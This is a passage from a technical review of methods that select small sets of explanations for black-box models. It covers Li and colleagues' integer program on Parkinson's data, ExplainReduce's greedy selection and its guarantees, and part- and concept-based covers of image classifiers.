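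Doing this can increase coverage, which the solver maximizes. Suppose one explainer is right at 60 of the 100 points in its ball, and another is right at 48 of 50. The second has 96% fidelity and covers 50 points. For the first, the solver can count the 60 agreements and only six of the disagreements, which gives 66 points at just over 90% fidelity. If only one explainer can be chosen, the program as printed selects the first, even though it is wrong at 40% of the points in its ball.

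This conclusion comes from reading the formulas, which have the same gap in the 2020 preprint and in Li's dissertation. By definition, zᵢⱼ is meant to be 1 whenever a chosen explainer's ball contains the point. The proof in the dissertation relies on this when it treats the sum of the zᵢⱼ as the number of points in the ball, but the constraints don't enforce it. The code used for the experiments may well have set these variables correctly, but that can't be determined from the formulas.

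This is easy to fix by adding the constraint zᵢⱼ ≥ wᵢ for every point j within the radius of explainer i, which forces the program to count every point in the ball. Filtering the candidates first has the same effect and makes the fidelity constraint unnecessary.

Without the repair, the program solves a different but reasonable problem. If φ is 1, it maximises the number of points that lie within a chosen explainer's radius and that the explainer labels correctly, which is close to loss coverage. However, the result could mislead people. A doctor who sees a floor of 90% will assume that an explainer is right for about nine in ten patients within its radius, but in the ten-point example it is right for only six.

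### Parkinson's disease and getting out of bed

Li and colleagues tested their method on two healthcare datasets, using a random forest as the black-box model for both. The first dataset came from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, a long-running study of how the disease develops. The dataset has records of 779 people, of whom 548 had Parkinson's disease or a related condition and 231 were healthy.

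The forest had to predict whether a person had Parkinson's disease and, as a second task, assign each person to one of five classes. The researchers had to create these classes because there is no agreed measure of the disease's progression. They took four scores, for movement, everyday activities, cognition and independence, from each patient's first seven visits, over about 21 months. Clustering the resulting lists of 28 numbers gave four subtypes, and healthy people formed the fifth class.

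The second dataset came from wearable sensors on 14 people aged 66 to 86. Older patients are most likely to fall when they get out of bed, so the forest had to recognise when someone was lying down, sitting on the bed or getting up. (The text of the dissertation names these three activities, while a chart caption refers to five classes.)

The candidate explainers were small decision trees. To build each one, the method sampled points within the radius, kept the features that carried the most information about the black-box model's output there (typically no more than five), and trained a tree on only those features. At the two middle radii tested, filtering the features gave simpler trees for the same fidelity when fidelity was above 0.6. It made little difference at the smallest and largest radii.

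Li and colleagues compared their method with five others. Two of these, submodular pick and anchors, build on local explanations. The other three were global: interpretable decision sets, an ordinary decision tree trained on the forest's outputs, and a tree trained by active learning, which also uses the black-box model to label newly generated inputs. According to the dissertation, they used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, with ten-fold cross-validation. They varied the budget for the methods that combine local explainers, and tried floors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in their own method.

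| Task | Compared with submodular pick and anchors | Compared with the two global trees |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, two classes | Higher coverage; higher fidelity only with a floor of 0.9 | No better in fidelity or coverage |
| Parkinson's, five classes | Higher coverage and fidelity | About 90% fidelity against 70%, but 40–50% coverage against 100% |
| Activity in bed | Higher coverage and fidelity | Higher fidelity, with the active-learning tree close behind; lower coverage |

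The lead in coverage over submodular pick and anchors held at every budget. For the two-class task, though, there was no reason to combine local explainers, since a single tree was at least as faithful and covered everybody. The bed data give only a little more support for combining them, because one global tree came close in fidelity and covered all the data. They also come from just 14 people, and readings from one person tend to resemble each other, so high coverage of those readings would not show that the explainers suit a new person.

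The solver's lead over submodular pick is little evidence for the value of exact optimisation. Submodular pick is designed to show many important features, so we would expect it to cover fewer points within a radius than a method designed for that purpose. The informative baseline would have been greedy selection for radius coverage after the same filter, but the experiments did not include it. Without that comparison, we don't know whether greedy selection would have come very close to the solver's result or fallen well short of it.

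Better candidates may also explain some of the lead. When Li and colleagues used LIME-type explainers in their own program, both fidelity and coverage were lower than with their small trees. Radius coverage depends only on centres and radii, so a better explainer can't cover more points within the same ball. If the floor works as intended, a better explainer can raise coverage only by meeting the floor where a worse one would fail.

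Li suggests that GLocalX could be run before the integer program. This would add merged rules to the pool while keeping the final choice exact, but the program would then need a measure of coverage that works for rules without a centre.

### Reliable explanations for fewer than half the patients

The abstract of the AAAI paper compares fidelity on multi-class tasks, 90% for the combined explainers and 70% for the global trees, without mentioning the difference in coverage. If an explanation succeeds when it covers a patient and agrees with the black-box model, the combined explainers succeed for about 40% of all patients (0.9 × 45%) and the global trees for about 70%.

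The two fidelity figures are also measured on different sets of patients. A global tree with 70% fidelity overall may do much better in the regions that the local explainers cover, since those could be the easy ones. With coverage at 45%, a tree that agreed with the model for 90% of the covered patients would need to agree for only about 54% of the others to average 70%. The combined explainers would then have no advantage anywhere. Scoring the trees on the covered patients alone would have shown whether this is so.

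There is still a good case for partial coverage in medicine. Suppose the combined explainers cover 45 of 100 patients. About five of those 45 explanations disagree with the black-box model. The other 55 patients get no explanation, and the doctor knows this because their measurements lie outside every radius. A global tree gives all 100 patients an explanation, but 30 of those explanations are wrong. Patients who rely on an explanation when they consent to treatment may be worse off with a wrong one than if they are told there isn't one.

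The doctor can spot many of the tree's failures too, by comparing its prediction for the patient with the black-box model's and ignoring the tree if they differ. This would leave 70 patients with a matching explanation, against about 40. But matching at one point is a weak test. A tree can give a patient the right label for reasons unrelated to the black-box model, and it may then go wrong as soon as one of the patient's measurements changes. An explainer that agrees with the model for 90% of similar patients gives better support for statements such as "the prediction would be different if this score were lower". Partial coverage is therefore most attractive when doctors want to reason about such changes, and less so when they only need a rough account of one prediction.

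Li similarly recommends giving more weight to coverage when explainers help with diagnosis and more to fidelity when they are meant to make predictions transparent. The user can make this choice by adjusting φ, whereas a global tree always covers everyone.

The objective gives every patient the same weight, so the program tends to select explanations that cover many similar patients. Patients with a rare subtype or an unusual combination of symptoms are likely to be left out, though their predictions may most need explaining. A hospital could give these patients more weight in the objective, which would preserve the greedy algorithm's guarantee, or set a minimum coverage for each subtype, which would require the solver.

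## ExplainReduce: greedy selection by prediction error

ExplainReduce, which Seppäläinen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and later revised, tests every explainer in the candidate pool on every data point, including points far from the input that the explainer describes. It then uses the errors to select explainers greedily. It uses no radius, whereas Li and colleagues count a point as covered when it lies within a chosen explainer's radius, even if the explainer gets that point wrong.

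### A matrix of errors and three objectives

The method first computes a loss matrix with a row for each explainer and a column for each data point. Each entry is the explainer's error in predicting the black-box model's output for that point. With 500 explainers and 500 points, this takes 250,000 predictions, which are quick to compute because the explainers are simple formulas.

The selection uses only this matrix, so it works the same way for LIME, SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory) and SmoothGrad (which averages the black-box model's slopes over points near the input). An explanation only needs to be able to make predictions for other inputs.

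Greedy selection then optimises one of three objectives:

- Loss coverage, the share of points that at least one chosen explainer predicts within the tolerance.
- Proxy loss, the average error when each point gets its best-fitting chosen explainer.
- A weighted mix, λ × loss coverage + (1 − λ) × (baseline − proxy loss) / baseline, where the baseline is the loss before any explainer is chosen.

By default, λ is 0.5 and the tolerance is the 30th percentile of the black-box model's errors on the training data. When Seppäläinen and colleagues chose six explainers from 500, varying the tolerance between the 10th and 50th percentiles hardly changed the loss on unseen data, and changing λ had a negligible effect.

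An earlier version of the paper combined loss and coverage differently. Until the selected subset reached a minimum coverage, the greedy algorithm scored each candidate by the loss it removed divided by the coverage it added. As printed, this formula works against its purpose, because if two candidates remove the same loss, the one that covers fewer new points scores higher. The weighted mix doesn't have this problem.

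### The greedy loop on a small matrix

In this invented matrix, the tolerance is 1 and the budget is two.

| Explainer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total loss | Points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 22 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 27 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| Highest loss | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 38 | – |

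To minimise proxy loss, greedy selection starts with A, which has the lowest total. Adding B would then bring the total down to 7, adding C to 9 and adding D to 10, so it adds B, giving a proxy loss of 7/6, or about 1.17. The best pair is B and D, with a total of 6 and a proxy loss of 1. Greedy selection misses this pair because A, a compromise that suits no point particularly well, already takes one of the two places.

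For loss coverage, greedy selection picks B first. C and D then tie, since each adds points 4 and 5. Neither covers point 6, so the coverage score doesn't reflect that D's error there is 3 and C's is 9.

The weighted mix takes it into account. With λ at 0.5 and the highest losses as the baseline, the scores are:

| Explainer | Score at the first step | Score once B is in |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.66 |
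| B | 0.46 | – |
| C | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The mix selects B and D, which gives a lower proxy loss here than greedily minimizing proxy loss does. On another matrix, the result could easily be reversed.

### What the guarantee bounds

Reducing loss has diminishing returns, just as coverage does. At any data point, a new explainer lowers the loss only if it beats the best explainer already selected, and then only by the difference between the two. If the selection has already been enlarged, its best explainer at that point is at least as good as before, so the difference can't be larger. This holds at every point, so it also holds on average. In the matrix, adding B to {D} lowers the total loss from 17 to 6, but adding B to {A, D} lowers it only from 10 to 5.

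The reduction in loss is therefore submodular, and the standard greedy guarantee applies to it. The earlier version of the paper said that no closed-form approximation ratio was available for proxy loss, and the revision proves this one:

baseline − greedy loss ≥ (1 − 1/e) × (baseline − lowest possible loss)

Greedy selection achieves at least 63.2% of the best possible reduction in loss, so its loss is at most 0.368 × baseline + 0.632 × lowest possible loss. This does not limit the greedy loss to any fixed multiple of the lowest possible loss. If the baseline is 1 and the best selection has a loss of 0.01, the guarantee allows greedy selection to end at 0.374, about 37 times the optimum.

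The earlier example of eight points and the sets A, B and C shows that such a bad result is possible. Suppose each explainer has a loss of 0.01 at the points it covers and 1 at the others. If greedy selection starts with A, it covers six points and ends with a loss of 0.2575, nearly 26 times the lowest possible loss of 0.01. This loss equals the limit for a budget of two. With larger budgets, the loss in worst-case pools can come as close as we like to 0.374.

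The guarantee also depends on the baseline, the starting loss chosen for when no explainer has been selected yet. *Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2014) describes the usual solution, a "phantom exemplar" that does at least as badly as every real candidate at every point and stays available in every selection. The smallest baseline of this kind gives each point its highest loss in the matrix.

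Seppäläinen and colleagues also allow the loss of a single model as the baseline. This works only if that model remains available as a fallback, because otherwise a selection can be worse than the baseline. For example, if A's total of 12 were the baseline, selecting C alone would give a reduction of −15.

A high baseline makes the guarantee easy to satisfy. In the matrix, greedy selection achieves a reduction of 31 out of a possible 32, or 97%. Doubling the phantom's losses would raise this to nearly 99% without changing the selection. The constants in interpretable decision sets have a similar but more extreme effect. Even with the smallest baseline, the guarantee for two explainers only limits the total loss to 14, while explainer A alone achieves 12.

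A more useful bound needs no baseline. It starts from the loss of the best single explainer, which is the first greedy choice and is easy to compute. As in the standard proof, each of the remaining k − 1 steps closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss that any k explainers can reach. With a budget of five, at most 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the gap between the best single explainer and the best five remains. In the matrix, this limits the total loss to 9, and greedy selection reaches 7.

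The 63.2% guarantee also holds for the weighted mix, but only for the combined score. Suppose some selection covers every point with zero loss, so its score is 1. With λ at 0.5, greedy selection could then meet the guarantee with a very low loss and only 27% coverage. A user who needs a minimum coverage has to check it separately.

### Greedy results against exact optima

Seppäläinen and colleagues compared greedy selections with the best possible ones on four datasets: air quality measurements, gas turbine sensor readings, particle jets and small organic molecules (QM9). They selected five LIME explanations from pools of 100. The table shows average losses on the training data, and its last column shows the average ratio of the greedy loss to the lowest possible loss.

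| Dataset | Greedy coverage | Best coverage | Share of best | Greedy loss | Lowest loss | Average loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Quality | 0.82 | 0.84 | 97% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Gas Turbine | 0.86 | 0.87 | 99% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| Jets | 0.86 | 0.87 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| QM9 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 98% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.25 |

Greedy selection achieves almost as much coverage as an exact search, and far more than the guaranteed minimum of 67.2% of the optimum for a budget of five. It looks much worse for loss, especially on Gas Turbine, where the average ratio is 2.08.

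However, that ratio exaggerates the difference. On Gas Turbine, the average greedy loss is 0.21 and the average lowest loss is 0.17, so the greedy loss is only about 24% higher. An average of ratios can be much higher than a ratio of averages if the lowest loss is close to zero in some runs. For example, a loss of 0.02 instead of 0.005 gives a ratio of 4, although few users would notice the difference. The losses varied widely between runs, so this probably explains most of the discrepancy.

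In Seppäläinen and colleagues' figures, the differences between exact and greedy selections shrink on unseen data but don't all disappear, although they write that the differences "vanish". The greedy search for low proxy loss averaged 1.11 times the loss of the exact selection on Air Quality and 1.20 times on Gas Turbine. That search and the greedy search for the weighted mix were both within about 11% of the exact selection on Jets and about 3% on QM9. The ratios varied by about 0.2 between runs on Air Quality and Gas Turbine, so the remaining gaps are uncertain.

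We would expect some shrinkage, because an exact search finds the five explainers that best fit 100 particular points, including accidents of that sample that don't recur in new data. Seppäläinen and colleagues also say that the weighted mix generalises better than the greedy search for proxy loss. On Air Quality, the mix's loss did stay at 0.47 on both training and unseen data, but the search for proxy loss still had a lower loss on unseen data, at 0.40.

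The exact comparison used small pools because Seppäläinen and colleagues expected an exact search for the lowest loss to take too much computation on larger ones. Yet operations researchers have studied this problem for decades as the p-median problem. In a typical example, a company chooses where to open p warehouses to minimize the total distance from customers to their nearest warehouse. Here, explainers correspond to warehouses, data points to customers, and losses to distances.

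The problem is NP-hard, but solvers can often handle large cases. *An efficient Benders decomposition for the p-median problem* (Durán, Alès and Elloumi, 2021) tests an exact method on about 200 instances with up to 115,475 customers and sites. The method was about ten times faster than earlier ones. In some instances, the distances violate the triangle inequality, as losses usually do.

Their solver doesn't store a variable for every pair of customer and site. It estimates one cost for each customer and adds a constraint only when the current solution underestimates that cost. For point 6 in the small matrix, one such constraint is

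loss at point 6 ≥ 9 − 7a − 6d

where a and d are 1 if the selection includes A or D, and 0 otherwise. The loss at that point is therefore at least 9 with neither explainer, 2 with A alone and 3 with D alone. If both are selected, this constraint allows a negative loss, and the solver adds another one to rule that out.

A pool of 500 explainers is small by these standards, but solving time also depends on the budget and the losses, so some pools of that size may be hard. A p-median solver is still worth trying before assuming that exact results are infeasible. Exact results could show whether greedy selection does as well on pools of 500 as on pools of 100.

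A related experiment suggests that it might. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Greedy Algorithm* (2020) used greedy selection to choose representative images from a collection of about 10,000, with the same kind of objective and a phantom exemplar. The greedy algorithm found an optimal selection every time. But the images belonged to only about 20 categories, so many may have been interchangeable, which would make the task easier than choosing explainers.

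### Five explainers instead of 500

Seppäläinen and colleagues used 12 datasets in their main experiments, half with numerical outputs and half with classes. The black-box models included random forests, neural networks and boosted models. On most datasets, about five explainers could match or beat the full set of 500 on unseen data. Greedy searches for low loss did at least as well as greedy searches for high coverage, and were particularly reliable with explanations from SLISEMAP.

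Five explainers can do better on new points than the 500 they were chosen from, even though the full set has a lower proxy loss. A new point gets an explainer that suits a nearby training point, which may not be the one that fits the new point best. With 500 to choose from, that explainer may fit few other points. A selected explainer has to work for many points, so it probably depends less on the noise around any one of them.

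Seppäläinen and colleagues also tried clustering the inputs, the explainers' coefficients or the columns of the loss matrix, and keeping the explainer closest to the centre of each cluster. With a full pool, this did almost as well as greedy selection. Even five random explainers were not much worse. When the pool was smaller, the gap between clustering and greedy selection grew.

This suggests that many different sets of five are adequate. If two explainers' predictions differ by at most 0.1 at every point, swapping one for the other changes the average absolute error by at most 0.1. A pool with many near-duplicates therefore has many near-optimal selections. A random sample of the possible explainers also makes a good pool, because it usually contains a close substitute for any explainer it leaves out. Seppäläinen and colleagues made 500 the default sample size after finding that it was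 enough, though larger samples tended to give somewhat lower losses. Sampling saves considerable time with SLISEMAP, because its computing time grows with the square of the number of data points.

One test used artificial data with a known answer: four clusters of points, each with its own linear formula plus some noise. ExplainReduce was run on SmoothGrad explanations of the data. The four selected explainers had coefficients close to those of the true formulas. Most new points were assigned to the right explainer, though real black-box models seldom divide so neatly into four parts.

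The particle-jet data are more realistic. Proton collisions can produce quarks or gluons, which decay into sprays of particles called jets. Seppäläinen and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets in simulated collisions, then reduced 500 SLISEMAP explanations to four logistic regression formulas. In physical theory, gluon jets tend to be wider. One formula gave large positive weights to two measures of width, and the forest was most confident about the jets this formula explained, whether they came from quarks or gluons. Another formula gave negative weights to momentum and to how closely the momentum follows the jet's direction. High values of both suggest a quark jet.

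The four formulas agree with theory and also resemble the averages of five clusters from the group's earlier analysis. Their agreement with theory is evidence that the forest learned some physics, provided that they imitate the forest closely. How closely they do so has to be measured separately, because a forest can make mistakes that an explanation should reveal.

### The comparison with other methods

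Seppäläinen and colleagues compared the weighted mix with submodular pick, GLocalX and Li and colleagues' integer program on all 12 datasets. They measured loss, coverage and instability, which is the average error when a point's explainer predicts its five nearest neighbours. ExplainReduce was competitive with the other methods and often better. It took seconds, while the slower methods took hundreds or thousands.

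The speed is a clear practical advantage, since ExplainReduce needs only a few thousand comparisons of rows in a matrix it has already computed. The results on quality are harder to interpret, because each method aims at something different:

| Method | What it optimises | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular pick | Feature coverage | 63.2% of the best coverage |
| GLocalX | Fit and rule length, one merge at a time | None |
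| Integer program | Radius coverage with a fidelity floor | Exact for its own objective |
| ExplainReduce | Loss coverage, proxy loss or a mix | 63.2% of the best coverage, loss reduction or mixed score |

ExplainReduce optimises loss and loss coverage, so it has an advantage on these measures. Submodular pick doesn't use prediction errors, and an exact solution to Li and colleagues' problem can still have a high average loss. The comparison shows that a user who wants low prediction errors should select for them directly. It doesn't show that greedy search is better than integer programming, because the two methods optimised different objectives. When both optimised the same objective, on the pools of 100, the exact search was slightly better.

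GLocalX was at a disadvantage on datasets with numerical outputs because it merges rules that predict classes. But when several rules applied to a new point, Seppäläinen and colleagues used the one with the highest accuracy on the test set. If they scored the methods on the same data, this would have overstated how well GLocalX works in practice.

### Assigning new points to explainers

The greedy guarantee assumes that every data point gets the chosen explainer with the lowest error. New inputs get the explainer of their nearest training point instead, and the guarantee doesn't cover the errors this introduces. Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend checking the selected explainers on separate validation data.

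Suppose the selection is A and B, and a new input has the errors in column 4 of the small matrix. If its nearest neighbour is point 3, where B fits best, nearest-neighbour assignment gives it B, with an error of 6, even though A's error is only 2.

Instability helps predict how often this will happen, because it measures an explainer's error when it is applied to neighbouring points. If instability is low, a new point can usually use its neighbour's explainer safely. Seppäläinen and colleagues report that the reduced sets were about as stable as the full ones. However, an average can hide boundaries where a small step leads to a large error. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simple model imitated a black-box model well across a neighbourhood but much less well close to the input it was meant to explain. Most of the sampled points were further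 away, where the fit was better.

ExplainReduce's objectives don't require points that share an explainer to be close together. One explainer may fit two distant groups of points while a group between them needs a different one. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the selection with a map on which each explainer has its own continuous region.

Nearest-neighbour assignment also makes the explanation larger than it seems, because the reader needs the training points and a record of which formula belongs to each point, as well as the five formulas. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes a similar difficulty with explanations that consist of a typical example. A person can't easily verify that an example is the nearest one without access to all the others. A fixed distance threshold, such as the radii of Li and colleagues, is easier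 to check, but it leaves some inputs with no explainer and others with several. Rules are easier still, although Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, point out that CFIRE can give one input rules for different classes.

Someone explaining a prediction usually already has the black-box model's output for that input. Choosing the explainer that best matches this output would avoid the nearest-neighbour search, but a match at a single point can be a coincidence. For example, y = x and y = −x both give 0 at x = 0, but as x increases, one rises and the other falls. It would be safer to run the black-box model on a few dozen slightly altered copies of the input and choose the explainer with the lowest average error on them. This takes extra computation for each new input, though far less than LIME, which uses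 thousands of copies, and the reader still has only five explainers to learn.

Another possibility is to blend the explainers. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes "soft assignment", in which several local models contribute to each prediction with weights that depend on the input. This avoids sudden jumps at the boundary between two explainers, but an input halfway between them gets a mixture of two formulas, which is harder to read than either, and the weights also need explaining. With hard assignment, a user could set a limit on the error near the new input and give no explanation if all five formulas exceed it.

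## Greedy set cover over logical explanations of image classifiers

Submodular pick and ExplainReduce are hard to apply to images because a patch of one photograph has no fixed counterpart in another. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by naming what each patch shows. An explanation such as "head and wing" can apply to many photographs of birds, so choosing a few explanations is again a coverage problem.

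### From patches to named parts

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, propose GEPC, a method with five steps:

1. People name the parts (head, wing, tail and so on) in a small share of the images. For the bird and car datasets, this was 15% of each class.
2. GEPC divides every other image into patches of similar pixels and finds the labelled image that looks most like it. Each patch gets the part name of the best-matching place in the labelled image.
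3. A search looks for minimal sufficient sets of patches. Here, a set is sufficient if the classifier still gives the class at least 90% of its original score after GEPC blurs everything else. One image often has several such sets.
4. GEPC replaces the patches with their part names, which turns each set into an expression such as "head and wing".
5. Greedy set cover chooses expressions until every image of the class has at least one of its own among them.

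This kind of sufficiency is weaker than that of abductive explanations, because GEPC checks it only with the rest of the image blurred, not with every possible replacement.

The fourth step makes the explanations comparable but discards detail. Two patches of the head become a single "head", and that word may mean the crown in one photograph and the throat in another.

### Covering six images

Suppose the search finds these expressions for six photographs of one species:

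| Image | Sufficient expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | head and wing; head and beak |
| 2 | head and wing; head and beak |
| 3 | head and wing |
| 4 | beak and tail; head and beak |
| 5 | beak and tail; head and beak |
| 6 | beak and tail |

Greedy selection starts with "head and beak", which covers four of the six images. It then adds "head and wing" to cover image 3 and "beak and tail" to cover image 6. It selects three expressions, although the last two alone would have covered all six images.

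Rathore and Tadepalli call the result a decision list and count each image towards the first expression that applies to it. In the example, "head and wing" gets a share of one sixth even though it applies to half the images, so a reader could easily conclude that this combination hardly matters to the classifier.

Order matters more in an ordinary decision list than in a GEPC list, because the rules predict different classes and the first one that applies decides. All the expressions in a GEPC list belong to the same class, so reordering them changes each one's share of the images but not which images the list covers, and GEPC's problem is plain set cover. *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) presents both an unordered cover for each class and an ordered list that sorts images into several classes. Finding the best ordered list is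 a separate NP-hard problem, and the usual bound for set cover doesn't apply to it directly.

That logarithmic bound is less of a concern for a GEPC list because the classes are small. The bird dataset has about 59 photographs of each species, and Rathore and Tadepalli use 70% of them, about 41, to build the list. If three expressions could cover all 41, greedy selection would need at most nine, which is still a readable list. In that worst case, the last four expressions would cover only five images between them. However, the bound compares greedy selection only with the best list that can be built from the expressions the search found, and the search may have missed useful ones.

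### Accuracy and coverage

Rathore and Tadepalli checked the part names on PartImageNet, a collection of about 24,000 images whose parts people had already labelled. GEPC named 84.28% of the patches correctly on average over 158 classes. Accuracy on the six classes they list separately ranges from 84.10% for walker hounds to 95.04% for sports cars, and is above the average for five of the six.

They measured coverage on a held-out 30% of the images and repeated the evaluation with five-fold cross-validation. They show the results as charts for a few classes and don't give an average list length, so we can't tell how short the lists usually are.

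They also tried expressions about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body". These covered more held-out images than plain part names did for birds and cars, but not for ImageNet. In their illustration, "head and body" covers 19% of the images while "head above body" covers 54%, because the second also includes images whose minimal sufficient set was "head, body and tail". The head and body patches alone were not enough in those images, so some of the extra coverage comes from a looser definition of an explanation.

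### Concepts and behaviours

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, to turn words such as "harbour" into directions in that space, so they don't need to label parts. They can then erase a concept from the classifier's internal representation of an image and see whether the prediction changes. The method isn't black-box, because it needs access to that representation, but the selection problem is the same.

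Here, an abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. Each concept has a sign showing whether it is positively or negatively present in the image.

Canizales and colleagues explain one behaviour at a time. A behaviour is a set of images that share a user-specified property, such as trucks that the model labels correctly or deer that it misclassifies as cars. They then try to cover as many images in the set as possible with K explanations, which is a maximum coverage problem, and choose the explanations greedily.

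For the four behaviours in the main results, the best method of erasing concepts covered every image with at most five explanations, and the runners-up needed at most ten. Sometimes one explanation was enough. For the images of deer that a VGG19 network misclassified as cars, erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed every prediction.

Full coverage with so few explanations is less surprising given that each image has hundreds of them. For correctly classified cars, one combination of methods found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image. It tested every explanation found for one image on all the others, which increases the overlap between the images' sets of explanations.

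The figures also leave out some images. Canizales and colleagues exclude an image if erasing the entire vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts doesn't change the classifier's prediction, because the vocabulary is then too poor to explain that prediction. When they tested CLIP as a classifier with 150 concepts, erasing all of them changed the prediction on at least 75% of the images with each erasure method. What they call full coverage could therefore omit up to a quarter of the images.

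### What a budget does to the long tail

Canizales and colleagues rank the explanations by coverage and find that a handful apply to many images, while most apply to very few. They conclude that an analyst needs to look at only a small subset. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the model usually works, but the explanations of rare failures may well be among those left out.

A fixed budget of explanations can leave unusual images unexplained. If five explanations cover 95% of 700 images, the other 35 have no explanation. Greedy selection tends to leave out images that share no explanation with a large group, and these are probably the unusual ones.

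The other way is harder to notice because it happens even at full coverage. Suppose that "harbour" is sufficient for most photographs of ships, and that a photographer's watermark is sufficient for three of those photographs. Once greedy selection has chosen "harbour", the three images count as covered. The watermark then adds no coverage, so even a larger budget gives no reason to choose it.

Treating each behaviour separately helps with known mistakes. Suppose a model gets 700 trucks right and 40 wrong. In a single pool, the greedy algorithm would choose an explanation that covers 50 new correct images over one that covers all 40 errors. With separate pools, the errors have their own budget. But correct predictions made for bad reasons, like those based on the watermark, stay in the large pool.

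An analyst could instead list the rare explanations and check them for odd concepts, or keep every explanation and search through them. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) keeps them all, since a faithful explanation of a vision model may contain thousands of rules. It stores the explanations in a database and uses a language model to translate questions such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" into database queries. The main model retrieved the right answer for 95% of 500 test questions, and for 80% when the questions contained spelling mistakes. The database retains rare explanations, but users have to think to ask about a rare failure.

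### Covered but not necessarily right

An image counts as covered when a chosen expression is among its explanations, even if those explanations are incorrect. Errors from earlier steps can therefore carry over into the cover undetected.

Part names are one source of error. If GEPC names 84% of patches correctly and its errors are independent, it names all three patches in a three-patch explanation correctly only about 60% of the time. Scattered errors tend to produce rare expressions, which greedy selection does not choose. Consistent errors are worse because they can produce common expressions. If GEPC regularly mistakes a branch for a foot, "head and foot" may cover enough images to be one of the first expressions chosen.

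An expression can also be correct for every image it covers and still not be very informative about the class. In an illustration by Vasu and colleagues, "wall and floor" covers 35% of living rooms and 32% of dining rooms. A cover for one class is built only from that class's images, so high coverage doesn't show whether an expression distinguishes that class from others. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge this and point out that their explanations are not surrogate models.

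The concepts also introduce errors. With CLIP as the classifier, the five broadest explanations for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal", and those for ships included "boat, sausage, wreck and sea". VGG19 had the least plausible explanations, and Canizales and colleagues suspect that translating its representations into CLIP's space may be part of the reason. The cover alone doesn't show whether an error comes from the classifier or the concepts.

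Their abductive explanations also rest on an assumption. They test whether a prediction survives when they erase all other concepts at once, and assume that it will also survive if some of those concepts return. To check this, they put up to ten random concepts back. The prediction held in 99% of cases for lakes that the model had mistaken for pasture, but in only 53% for rivers it had mistaken for annual crops. (The contrastive explanations don't need this assumption.)

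A user can test a finished cover without much computation by taking held-out images that contain the named parts, blurring everything else, and running the classifier again. Doing the same with images of other classes would show how often the expression leads to the wrong class.

### One set of features for all inputs

All the methods so far explain inputs individually and then choose among the explanations. Another approach looks for a small set of features that determines most of the model's predictions. The global sufficiency of a feature set S is the probability that the model gives the same prediction for a randomly drawn input and a second random input that agrees with it on the features in S. The aim is to find the smallest S whose global sufficiency reaches a threshold, such as 0.9.

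The result contains less information than a cover. It may show that income and debt determine most loan decisions, but not which incomes lead to a refusal.

If the threshold is 1, there is only one minimal globally sufficient set of features, because, as *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves, the features common to any two globally sufficient sets are themselves globally sufficient. A single prediction, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. But the global set has to include every feature that ever affects a prediction, which may be nearly all of them.

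In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) therefore study lower thresholds. They prove that adding a feature to S never reduces its global sufficiency, although it can reduce the sufficiency for a particular input. Suppose a model approves 70% of the applicants with a certain income. Two random applicants from this group get the same decision with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Now suppose age splits the group into equal halves, with approval rates of 90% and 50%. The probability that two random applicants from the same half get the same decision is 0.82 in the first half and 0.5 in the second, an average of 0.66. Splitting a group never lowers this average, because squaring is convex. But for an approved applicant in the second half, the share of similar applicants who get the same decision falls from 70% to 50%.

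This makes a minimal global set easy to find. An algorithm can start with all the features and remove them one at a time, as long as the sufficiency stays above the threshold. The set is minimal once no single feature can be removed, because then no group can be removed either. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions efficiently. The corresponding problem for single predictions of neural networks and tree ensembles is NP-hard.

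A minimal set need not be the smallest one. To approximate the smallest set, Bassan and colleagues add features greedily until the sufficiency reaches the threshold. If the features are independent, global sufficiency is supermodular, the opposite of submodular, so a feature can add more when the set is larger. The usual guarantee for greedy selection then fails, but they prove a weaker one, which limits the greedy set to a multiple of the smallest possible size. The multiple is constant for a fixed dataset, but it depends on how much more a feature adds when added last than when added first. (The printed formula inverts this ratio, so as written the ratio would not weaken the guarantee however strongly the features interact.) For global contrastive sets, whose features change predictions when they vary, returns diminish, and the multiple is logarithmic in the size of the dataset. For a single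 prediction, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any bounded multiple unless P = NP, even on a dataset with one point.

The greedy results rely on demanding assumptions, including that features are independent. If features are exactly independent in a dataset, every combination of their values has to occur in it, so a dataset of 500 rows can have at most eight features that vary, and 20 such features need over a million rows. Image parts are also far from independent, since a photograph that shows a beak nearly always shows a head.

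### Sparse samples and interacting features

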